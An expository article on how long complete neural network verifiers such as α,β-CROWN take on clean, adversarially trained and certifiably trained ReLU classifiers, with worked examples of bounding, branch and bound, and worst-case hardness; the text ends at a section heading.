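# How long complete neural network verification takes on clean, adversarially trained and certifiably trained networks

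## What a complete verifier does and how its running time is measured

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole region of inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Much of the work concerns image classifiers. A change to the pixels that no person would notice can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and a tester who has tried a thousand such changes without causing an error has not ruled out that another change would cause one. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that a stated property holds for every input in the region or finds an input that breaks it. The time needed ranges from a fraction of a second to too long to be practical, depending on the size of the network and how it was trained.

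### Networks, margins and robustness

The networks in question are chains of simple layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers z that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. A ReLU network ("rectified linear unit") then replaces every negative entry by zero, so that a layer computes

max(zW + b, 0)

entry by entry, with one ReLU unit for each entry. The first layer receives the input, which for an image is its pixel values. The last layer omits the replacement by zero, and its outputs are scores, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Without the ReLU step the whole chain would reduce to a single linear function, and verifying it would be easy.

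Take an input x whose correct class has the score s(x), and some other class with the score t(x). The difference s(x) − t(x) is the margin, and the network prefers the correct class as long as the margin is positive. Local robustness is the property that this preference survives every small change to one particular input x₀. "Small" usually means that no coordinate moves by more than a perturbation radius ε, so the permitted inputs form a box B around x₀. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, write the question as a minimisation. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every wrong class,

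min over x′ in B of s(x′) − t(x′) > 0.

A negative minimum means that some permitted change makes the network misclassify the input. Other properties take the same form. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, states the general task as proving F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine a neural controller with a model of the machine it steers.

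### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A small example shows how incomplete and complete verifiers differ. The input is a single number x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. The sum equals the absolute value of x, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the property holds. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the bounding method that takes the least compute, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. It bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so its lower limit on the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This limit is valid but too loose to prove the property, because IBP doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never large together. An incomplete verifier stops here and returns "unknown". A complete verifier can split the input range at x = 0 and bound each half again. One of the units is zero in each half, so the lower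 limit rises to 0.5, which proves the property.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verification algorithm as sound if every counterexample it produces is genuine and every proof is valid, and as complete if it produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. Interval bounds are sound but not complete. Completeness without soundness is worthless, since a program could achieve it by answering "proved" to every question. For that reason, "complete" in this literature usually means "sound and complete", as *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) notes.

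A verifier's theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample very close to the boundary can pass or fail depending on which software evaluates the network.

The guarantee that a complete verifier finishes in finite time is weak, because that time can be very long. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers struggle with deep networks because of their exponential running time, and incomplete verifiers because of their loss of precision.

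### Clean, adversarial and certified training

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small on average over a set of labelled examples. The loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the network's scores for the input x favour classes other than the label y. Clean training, which some papers call standard or natural training, minimises

average of L(x, y)

over the examples as they stand. Nothing in this objective refers to the inputs around each example, and clean networks are the ones that small perturbations fool most easily.

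Adversarial training replaces each example by the worst input near it. The objective, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2018, is to minimise

average of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(x′, y) ],

where B(x) is the box around x. Computing the inner maximum exactly would be as hard as verification itself, so the training program estimates it with an attack. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in directions that raise the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. The attack may miss the true worst case, so its result is at most the maximum. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the outcome as networks that resist attacks far better than clean ones but carry no guarantee, and that a stronger attack may still defeat.

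Certified training errs on the other side. An incomplete verifier computes a lower limit on every margin over the box, and the loss at those limits is a number U(x, y) that is at least as large as the true worst case:

loss at the PGD input ≤ max over x′ in B(x) of L(x′, y) ≤ U(x, y).

Minimising the average of U pushes the network towards weights for which quickly computed bounds are enough for a proof. The best current methods compute U with IBP, although its bounds are loose. Networks trained this way generally do far worse on unperturbed inputs than clean networks, and recent methods soften the objective to recover some of that accuracy. MTL-IBP minimises αU plus (1 − α) times the loss at the PGD input, with a weight α between 0 and 1. SABR passes a smaller box, centred on an input that PGD found, through the network. Kaulen and colleagues observe that certain settings reduce both methods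 to plain adversarial training. Certifiably trained networks may therefore differ widely in how much work they leave for a complete verifier.

### Three endings and one average

A run of a complete verifier on one instance (one network, one property and one time limit) ends with a counterexample, a proof or a timeout. The verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial returns "falsified", "verified" or "unknown". Many results tables instead use "sat" and "unsat", which newcomers easily read backwards. These terms refer to whether a violating input exists, so "sat" means a counterexample and "unsat" means a proof. Runs that crash or run out of memory are usually grouped with the timeouts.

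A mean running time combines runs that end in a counterexample, a proof or a timeout, and the recorded time means something different in each case. A counterexample is a single point, which an attack that needs little computation can sometimes find immediately. A proof has to cover every point of the region. When a run times out, the recorded time is the limit the experimenter chose, and the verifier might have found a proof or counterexample a minute later or never.

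To illustrate the effect, suppose a verifier examines ten correctly classified images. It finds counterexamples for three, after 1, 1 and 2 seconds. It can prove six robust, in 6, 10, 20, 40, 200 and 1,500 seconds. The tenth is still undecided after an hour.

| Time limit | Counterexamples | Proofs | Timeouts | Mean, timeouts counted at the limit | Mean, timeouts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
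| 60 s | 3 | 4 | 3 | 26 s | 11 s |
| 600 s | 3 | 5 | 2 | 148 s | 35 s |
| 3,600 s | 3 | 6 | 1 | 538 s | 198 s |

Every row uses the same verifier, network and images, but the mean grows twentyfold as the time limit rises, while the median stays at 15 seconds. Suppose a second network is more fragile, so that the images that took 40, 200 and 1,500 seconds to prove have counterexamples instead, each found in 2 seconds. The mean under the 600-second limit drops from 148 to about 65 seconds because fewer images are robust, and the remaining proofs take as long as before.

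Published results treat unsolved runs in different ways. *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification* (König, 2025) counts an unsolved run as 3,600 seconds, the time limit, but averages only over instances that at least one of the compared verifiers solved. The 2020 competition for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, counted an unsolved run as twice the time limit (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021, *SAT Competition 2020*). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) stops each query after 45 seconds of branch and bound and excludes timeouts, which make up between 1 and 5 percent of the runs in its main results, from its robustness statistics.

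König's counts show how much the convention matters. He ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 instances from ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Together they solved 972 instances, of which one verifier, VeriNet, solved 841. If each instance that VeriNet did not solve counts as 3,600 seconds, its mean time is about 17 seconds over the 841 it solved, 500 seconds over the 972 and about 2,400 seconds over all 2,500. The 131 instances that VeriNet missed among the 972 account for about 485 of the 500 seconds. The mix of proofs and counterexamples also varies widely. On CIFAR-10, 946 of the 972 solved instances ended in counterexamples, whereas on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 1,744 of 1,913 ended in proofs. Differences in mean time between the two datasets therefore largely reflect this difference in mix.

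Unequal time limits can exaggerate a speed-up. Xiao and colleagues report a mean of 2,970 seconds for an adversarially trained MNIST network and 11.71 seconds for one whose training also removed small weights, a ratio of about 250. They state that the limit per image was 3,600 seconds for the first network and 120 seconds for the second. If both limits had been 120 seconds, the first mean could hardly have exceeded 120 seconds, and the ratio would have been about ten at most. The factor of 250 therefore doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The improvement is real, though, since the verifier proved 89 percent of images robust on the second network within the shorter limit and only 19 percent on the first within the longer one.

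Running time also depends on hardware. In König's study, three verifiers running on graphics processors solved 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances and five running on ordinary processors solved 972, with the same number of instances and the same one-hour limit. The runs on graphics processors had no memory cap, while those on ordinary processors were limited to 3 gigabytes each, so processor speed may not explain the whole difference. For very short runs, the program's start-up time also matters, and Ladner and colleagues measure it on trivial networks and correct for it.

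### Reading a cactus plot

Averages do not show whether a program saves time on easy instances or on hard ones, as *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting* (2020) notes, so researchers on SAT solvers compare whole distributions. A cactus plot sorts the running times from low to high and omits the runs that timed out (*Comparison of SAT-based and ASP-based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement*, 2023). The horizontal axis counts instances and the vertical axis gives time, so a good verifier has a curve that stays low and reaches far to the right. Many authors swap the axes, as Biere, Fleury and colleagues do in *The SAT Museum* (2023), so that a higher curve means more instances solved and a curve further to the left means faster solving.

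With time on the horizontal axis, the curve for the ten invented runs shows 5 instances solved after 10 seconds, 7 after a minute, 8 after ten minutes and 9 after an hour. A shorter time limit would cut the curve off earlier but leave the rest unchanged, so the limit affects the curve less than it affects the mean. The long, nearly flat stretch on the right is typical of hard problems, where a lot of extra time solves only a few more instances.

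Unless it has separate curves for proofs and counterexamples, such a plot mixes the two, as the mean does. A curve can also flatten for reasons other than the difficulty of the instances. In König's experiments on MNIST, the verifier Neurify was often the fastest on the instances it solved, but its curve levelled off early, largely because many of the networks expected images in a format that it could not read.

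### The interval around true robust accuracy

Running time matters most for robust accuracy, the figure that papers on robustness usually report first. The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which no permitted perturbation changes the class. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within the time limit. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because every input it counts is robust but it leaves out robust inputs on which the verifier timed out. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack such as PGD finds no adversarial input. This is an upper bound, because the attack may miss an adversarial input that exists.

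True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the unresolved inputs are those with neither a proof nor a counterexample. If an attack finds the same three counterexamples as the verifier in the invented runs, accuracy under attack is 70 percent. Certified accuracy is 40 percent with a limit of one minute, 50 percent with ten minutes and 60 percent with an hour. The two figures would be equal if every run finished and the counterexamples that only the verifier found were subtracted from accuracy under attack.

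A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that verification is slow. Xiao and colleagues proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust on an adversarially trained network that classified 99.17 percent of unperturbed test images correctly. Verification took a mean of 2,970 seconds per image against a limit of 3,600, so most of the other 81 images must have run for close to an hour or timed out, and they may well have been robust.

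## How branch-and-bound verifiers work and why their time grows

Most complete verifiers try a quick attack first, then compute bounds over the whole region, and split the region into subproblems only if those bounds are too loose to settle the question. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, normally works in this order. A run can end at any of the three stages, so its time depends mostly on which stage it reaches and, if it starts splitting, on how many subproblems it creates.

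A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show every stage. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the units compute p = max(x, 0) and q = max(x − 0.5, 0), and the output is

f(x) = 0.2 + p − 2q.

The verifier must prove that f(x) > 0 for every permitted x. This property holds because f equals 0.2 for all negative x, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.2 at x = 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 0.2.

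### The attack

Li and colleagues write that the verifier first runs a PGD attack from a large batch of starting points to try to lower f. In the example, the attack finds no violation because none exists.

If the constant is −0.1 instead of 0.2, every x from −1 to 0 gives f(x) = −0.1, so the attack can return x = −1 as a counterexample, which ends the run. An attack that starts at x = 0.3 also succeeds, because f slopes down to the left and turns negative below x = 0.1. From x = 0.7, f slopes down to the right and turns negative above x = 0.9. The whole run takes a handful of evaluations of the network and its gradient, and would take about as few on a network with a million units. In larger networks, though, the violating inputs may occupy only a small part of the region, which the attack does not reach by following the slopes. α,β-CROWN therefore repeats the attack later, inside the subproblems.

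### Interval and linear bounds

If the attack fails, the verifier computes a lower bound on f. Interval bounds put p between 0 and 1. The input of q lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so q lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on f is then 0.2 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.8. This calculation again combines values that no single x produces, here p = 0 and q = 0.5.

Linear bounds keep track of x. Write z for the input of a ReLU unit and suppose that an earlier calculation has shown l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on and its output is z. If u ≤ 0 it is always off and its output is 0. In both cases the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u the unit is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

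αz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range from l to u. The gap between the line and the graph is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, but only about 0.01 for a range from −1 to 0.01. An unstable unit therefore loosens the bounds more when its range extends far on both sides of zero.

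CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, carries such lines backwards through the network. It starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU units. For a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight by its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the last layer's inputs. These are in turn weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLU units, so the same replacement works again, layer by layer, until only a linear function a·x + c of the network's input is left. Its minimum over the box of radius ε around x₀ is

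a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …),

because the worst input moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the function.

In the example, p has a positive weight, so αx replaces it. The unit q has a negative weight and a range from −1.5 to 0.5, so the upper line 0.25(x + 1) replaces it. Together they give

f(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.3 + (α − 0.5)x,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over x from −1 to 1 is −0.3 − |α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 or of 1 yields −0.8, no better than the intervals. Zhang and colleagues choose between these two values with a simple rule, slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the ReLU as small as possible. On deeper networks the backward pass usually beats plain intervals by a wide margin, since it preserves the dependence of all the units on the same input.

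The same network is much easier to verify on a smaller region. With x between −0.4 and 0.4, the input of q never exceeds −0.1, so q is always off and f is just 0.2 + p. Intervals now give the exact minimum of 0.2, and no split is needed. With a linear lower bound on p, slope 0 also gives 0.2, but the rule picks slope 1 because p's input range extends equally far on both sides of zero, and slope 1 gives only −0.2. A rule that considers each unit alone can therefore miss a proof that plain intervals give.

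### Optimising the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. α-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Beta-CROWN*, uses gradient ascent to adjust all the slopes and raise the lower bound. On the original region, the bound −0.3 − |α − 0.5| rises from −0.8 at α = 1 to −0.7 at α = 0.9 and reaches its best value, −0.3, at α = 0.5. If the verifier stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

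The ranges l and u of the hidden units come from the same kind of calculation, so they have their own slopes to optimise. Wang and colleagues count on the order of L²d² variables if every hidden unit in a network with L layers of d units has a separate set of slopes. This is too many, so they let the units in each layer share a set, which reduces the number to the order of L²d.

With optimised slopes, the lower bound in the example is −0.3. The true minimum is 0.2, so the relaxation gap is 0.5. This gap is larger than the margin of 0.2, so the property is still unproved.

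### Splitting on an unstable ReLU

Branch and bound picks an unstable unit and makes two subproblems, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is negative, so the unit is stable in both. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The verifier keeps a lower bound on f for every open subproblem. It also keeps an upper bound on the true minimum, which is the smallest output it has computed at any actual input. It discards a subproblem as soon as the subproblem's lower bound is positive and splits it again if the bound is negative. The run ends with a proof when no subproblem remains, or with a counterexample when the upper bound falls below zero.

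Splitting the example on p divides the input range at x = 0. In the left half, p is off. The input of q is at most −0.5, so q is also off and f equals 0.2 throughout. In the right half, p equals x and the input of q ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the upper line of q is 0.5x. The bound becomes 0.2 + x − 2 × 0.5x = 0.2. The verifier has now proved both halves, so it stops after one split.

| Method, for x between −1 and 1 | Lower bound on f |
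|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | −0.8 |
| Linear bounds, best slope (0.5) | −0.3 |
| One split at x = 0, old range for q | −0.3 on both halves |
| One split at x = 0, new range for q | 0.2 on both halves |
| True minimum | 0.2 |

The fourth row shows that the improvement comes entirely from the tighter range that splitting on p allows for q. If the verifier splits on p but keeps the old range of −1.5 to 0.5 for q, both halves stay at −0.3.

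A verifier can also split the input range, as α,β-CROWN does on the control problems in Li and colleagues' work. In the example, the two kinds of split are the same. But a colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of one hardly changes the bounds. De Palma and colleagues report that splitting on ReLU units works better for convolutional networks with around a thousand units. The size of the search can depend considerably on which unit the verifier splits first.

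### Split constraints as multipliers

With one input, the condition x ≥ 0 shortens the interval. In a network with many inputs, the condition z ≥ 0 on a hidden unit cuts the box along a slanted surface. The remaining piece is no longer a box, so the formula for minimising a linear function over a box doesn't apply. Older verifiers passed each piece to a linear programming solver, a general program for minimising linear functions under linear constraints. These solvers handle the cut exactly, but they are slow and run poorly on graphics processors.

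β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, moves the constraint into the function. Let g(x) be the linear lower bound on f, and let the subproblem require z(x) ≥ 0. For any number β ≥ 0, the term −βz(x) is zero or negative on the permitted piece, so subtracting βz(x) can only lower g there. It follows that

min of g(x) over the piece ≥ min of [g(x) − βz(x)] over the whole box.

The right-hand side is again a linear function over a box, so the formula still applies. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent can tune β and the slopes together to raise the bound. For a subproblem that requires z < 0, the verifier adds βz.

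In the right half of the example, with the old range for q, the linear bound is −0.3 + 0.5x. The calculation leaves out the condition x ≥ 0 and minimises this bound over the whole interval from −1 to 1, which gives −0.8. Subtracting βx with β = 0.5 leaves the constant −0.3, the value in the fourth row of the table. Subtracting βx also tightens the range of q. In the left half, where x < 0, the verifier needs the largest value of x − 0.5. Setting β = 1 leaves −0.5, so the input of q is at most −0.5 and q is off.

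Multipliers also reveal subproblems that contain no input. The combination "p off, q on" is one, because it would need an x that is both below 0 and at least 0.5. Here f would be 1.2 − 2x, and multipliers of β for q and β + 2 for p turn the bound into 1.2 + 0.5β. This bound grows without limit as β increases, which can only happen if the subproblem is empty, so the verifier drops it. Plain CROWN cannot detect empty subproblems, so Wang and colleagues point out that CROWN with branch and bound is not a complete verifier on its own. They prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete. Once every unstable unit has been split, the network is linear on each piece, and the best multipliers give the exact minimum there.

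### SMT and mixed-integer encodings

Other complete verifiers hand the network to a general-purpose solver or adapt one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for arithmetic. The obvious encoding treats each ReLU as a choice between on and off, so the solver can have to check 2ⁿ cases for a network with n units. Reluplex instead gives each unit separate input and output variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one by one with the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if the corrections don't work. In the paper's experiments, many units never had to be addressed, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more.

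A mixed-integer program describes an unstable unit with output y by a variable s that may only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and s = 0 forces y = 0. The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating s from the last two conditions then leaves y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. To reach an exact answer, the solver fixes the s variables one at a time, which is again branch and bound on ReLU units. Xiao and colleagues measured their running times with a verifier of this type. The approach is still used for small networks. α,β-CROWN includes it, and on some small fully connected networks Wang and colleagues spent 80 percent of the time budget calculating the hidden ranges with mixed-integer programming before splitting began.

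### The cost of bounding one subproblem

Whatever the encoding, the time of a run that reaches the splitting stage is roughly

number of subproblems × time to bound one.

The time to bound one subproblem grows only moderately with the size of the network. In a network with m layers of n units each, the backward pass bounds a single margin by carrying one row of n coefficients through the m layers. Each layer multiplies the row by an n-by-n matrix, which takes n² multiplications. The whole pass therefore takes about mn² multiplications, which is of the same order as one evaluation of the network.

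The pass needs a range for every hidden unit, however, and each range requires a backward pass of its own. For the n units of layer k, the verifier carries n rows back through k layers, at a cost of kn³. Summed over all layers this is

n³(1 + 2 + … + m) = n³ · m(m + 1)/2,

which grows like m²n³. Twice the depth takes about four times the work and twice the width eight times. Zhang and colleagues derive the same order, m²n³, for CROWN, and *Certified but Private* (2026), a paper on proving network guarantees without revealing the weights, reaches it by counting two nested loops over the layers with an n-by-n product inside.

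Measured times follow the formula only loosely. On one processor core, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 16.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a network with seven layers of 1,024 units and 49.3 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. The second network took 3.0 times as long as the first, while the formula predicts 5.9 times. Each time covers a search over several radii, and the formula doesn't include the width of the input layer, which is the same for both networks.

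Computing the hidden ranges is thus by far the largest part of the work, and De Palma and colleagues note that it easily becomes the bottleneck. A verifier can avoid this work by keeping the ranges from before the split. With six layers of 1,000 units, a subproblem then takes about 6 million multiplications instead of 21 billion. But in the worked example, the split did not improve the bound at all when the old range for q was kept. Verifiers therefore have to balance solving many subproblems with loose bounds against solving a few with tight bounds.

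Wang and colleagues report both the running time and the number of subproblems, or branches, so the time per branch can be calculated. They tested 100 properties on a CIFAR-10 network that they call Base, with a limit of one hour per property. An older verifier that bounds with linear programs took a mean of 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches, or about 2.3 seconds per branch. β-CROWN with the same rule for choosing splits took a mean of 226 seconds and 509,609 branches, or less than half a millisecond per branch. Part of this difference comes from graphics hardware. The share of timeouts fell from 36 to 6 percent. β-CROWN's six timeouts, at an hour each, account for about 216 of the 226 seconds, so the typical property took far less than the mean.

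The number of subproblems varies even more than the time to bound one. With the same verifier and the same rule, a network called Deep needed an average of 205 branches and had no timeouts, while Base needed an average of half a million. The properties use different radii, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a deeper network evidently doesn't have to be slower to verify.

### The number of subproblems

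Each split stabilises one unit. With u unstable units there are at most 2ᵘ combinations of on and off, so the search bounds at most 2ᵘ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, including the intermediate ones. At 2,000 subproblems a second, close to β-CROWN's average on Base, 20 unstable units would take up to 17 minutes, 30 up to 12 days and 40 up to 35 years. Image classifiers often have hundreds or thousands of unstable units.

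Real runs finish because they need far fewer subproblems than this limit. In the example u is 2, so there are four combinations, one of which is empty. The verifier needed only two subproblems because splitting p stabilised q in the left half and tightened q's bounds enough in the right half. The exponential formula gives an upper limit on the search but doesn't predict how much of it a particular network requires.

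### What is hard in the worst case

No verifier can avoid the exponential growth on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Katz and colleagues prove this by translating 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, into neural network verification. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a logical formula true, where each clause has three parts, as in "A or not B or C".

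The translation gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not B" becomes 1 − B. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit and a constant:

clause value = 1 − max(0, 1 − sum of its three parts).

A clause's value is 0 if all three of its parts are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "A or not B or C" the formula simplifies to 1 − max(0, B − A − C), which is 0 only when B is true and A and C are false. A final unit adds the values of all n clauses, and the sum is n only if every clause is true.

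The inputs of a network can also take values such as 0.5, and the construction has to rule these out. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose doesn't do so, since it equals 0 at 0.5 and their condition permits 0. A different expression closes the hole. For x between 0 and 1,

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the property can require this output to be zero for every input. The network then has an input with clause sum n and all these outputs at zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A program that always found such an input quickly, or proved that none exists, would also solve 3-SAT quickly. In the other direction, a correct guess of which units are on makes the network linear, and a linear program can then find the violating input in polynomial time, so the problem is no harder than NP-complete.

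The translation also explains why counterexamples are short but proofs that none exist can be long. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, just as a counterexample is a short proof that a network is fragile, and it can be checked with one evaluation of the network. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a formula has no solution or that a network has no counterexample. The proof that branch and bound produces is its whole list of subproblems.

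Approximating the answer is hard too. An incomplete verifier returns a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial one. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measure this distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of units (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 units). The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, any algorithm with this guarantee takes time exponential in some fixed power of n. The theorem applies only to this measure of distance, not to the box of radius ε that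 most robustness studies use.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size. The proofs use networks whose weights were chosen to imitate a logical formula, not learned by gradient descent on labelled images, so the theorems do not establish whether trained networks are hard to verify. Weng and colleagues themselves found a large difference between the worst case and the networks they tested. On small networks where Reluplex could compute the exact distance, their fast method came within a factor of two to three of it and ran more than 10,000 times faster. The theorems also classify instances by size alone, so they cannot explain how training affects verification time for networks with the same layers.

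### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

For a single unstable ReLU unit with input z between l and u, the tightest convex enclosure is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and z and above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that before any split, a large family of fast verifiers, including CROWN, cannot compute tighter bounds than the linear program that uses this triangle for every unit. Methods that reformulate the problem with Lagrange multipliers for the layers have the same limit.

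In the worked example, the triangle replaces p by max(x, 0) and q by its upper line. The resulting bound, 0.2 + max(x, 0) − 0.5(x + 1), is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.3. The optimised slope gave the same value. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the hidden ranges are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers always give exactly the optimum of the linear program. The ranges of p and q in the example are already exact, so no method in this family can prove the property without splitting.

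Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how much the limit matters in practice. They solved the linear program to optimality for networks with clean and robust training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The radius within which this proved an input safe was only slightly larger than the radius from a much faster existing method. The smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial input was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the one the linear program proved safe. PGD may have missed closer adversarial inputs, which would explain some of this gap, but they conclude that better solvers for the same relaxation will not close it.

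*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter relaxation that treats a unit as a function of all the values that feed into it, rather than of their weighted sum z alone, and its experiments show substantial gains. Semidefinite relaxations, which also capture products of variables, can be tighter than linear ones too, but Wang and colleagues say one such method takes two to three hours for a single property. The tightest possible relaxation of a whole network would be as hard to compute as the answer itself. A verifier therefore has to either spend longer on each subproblem to reduce the relaxation gap or solve more subproblems.

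### Running time by margin and relaxation gap

Replacing the constant 0.2 in the worked example with c changes only the margin. The true minimum becomes c. Intervals give a lower bound of c − 1, optimised slopes give c − 0.5, and one split gives c. If c is negative, the attack finds a counterexample and ends the run. If c is above 1, intervals prove the property immediately. Between 0.5 and 1 the verifier needs optimised slopes, and between 0 and 0.5 it has to split.

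One split adds little work, but the number of splits needed grows exponentially as the network gets wider. Suppose a network has 20 separate inputs, each with its own pair of units like p and q, and its output is c plus the sum of all the pairs. The true minimum is still c, but each unsplit pair lowers the best bound by 0.5, so the initial relaxation gap is 10. Each split removes the gap of one pair, and the verifier has to keep splitting in every branch until the remaining gap is smaller than c.

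| True minimum c | Splits needed in every branch | Subproblems bounded | Time at 2,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | none, the attack succeeds | 0 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2,097,151 | about 17 minutes |
| 5.2 | 10 | 2,047 | about 1 second |
| 10.2 | 0 | 1 | under a millisecond |

The networks in all four rows have 40 unstable units and differ only in one constant. The run is slowest when the network's minimum is positive but small. Moving that minimum slightly below zero makes the run almost instantaneous, and moving it up by 5 cuts the time by a factor of a thousand. With 30 pairs instead of 20, the run for c = 0.2 would take 12 days. Real networks are less regular, since one split usually tightens the ranges of many later units and the first splits remove more of the relaxation gap than the last. But the number of splits still depends on how much of that gap the verifier has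 to remove before the margin exceeds what is left.

A run should therefore be short when a counterexample is easy to find or when the margin is larger than the relaxation gap. It should take longer when the property holds by less than the gap, or when counterexamples exist but are too rare for the attack to find.

Clean training does nothing to keep the margin positive around an example. At the radii commonly used in robustness studies, the minimum margin should therefore be clearly negative for most images, and attacks should find counterexamples and end most runs within seconds. The remaining images should be slow to verify, because clean training does nothing to reduce the relaxation gap either. At much smaller radii, more images are robust, so the same network should take far longer to verify.

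Adversarial training raises the network's margin at the inputs that PGD finds, so the true minimum margin is positive for more images. Its objective doesn't include computed bounds, so a network can satisfy it while hundreds of units remain unstable. Many images should therefore be slow to verify, because neither an attack nor a single bounding pass settles them. Wang and colleagues' results on an adversarially trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.3 are consistent with this. A single CROWN pass took 0.1 seconds and proved 1 percent of the images robust. The full verifier proved 70.5 percent, in a mean of 21 seconds, and PGD put the upper limit at 76.5 percent. Nearly all the images proved robust therefore needed optimised slopes or splits. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255, however, a single pass proved 35.5 percent and the full verifier 44 percent, with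 an upper limit of 50 percent. The number of slow images therefore depends on more than adversarial training, and the radius is one obvious reason for the difference.

Certified training minimises a loss computed from the bounds, so it both raises the margin and reduces the relaxation gap. Most robust images should therefore need one pass or a few splits. Salman and colleagues cite an early observation that a mixed-integer verifier was fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones. The advantage should shrink when methods such as MTL-IBP are set to give the bounds little weight, because the objective then approaches that of adversarial training.

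By the same reasoning, verification time on a single image should rise and then fall as the radius grows. At a tiny radius, few units are unstable and one pass is enough. As the radius increases, the minimum falls and the relaxation gap widens, so the time should climb steeply until the minimum crosses zero, then drop once counterexamples become common. The minimum should cross zero at a small radius on a clean network, where the gap is still modest, and at a larger radius on an adversarially trained network, where more units are unstable and their ranges are wider. The slowest runs should therefore take longer on the adversarially trained network.

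## Experiments comparing clean and adversarially trained networks

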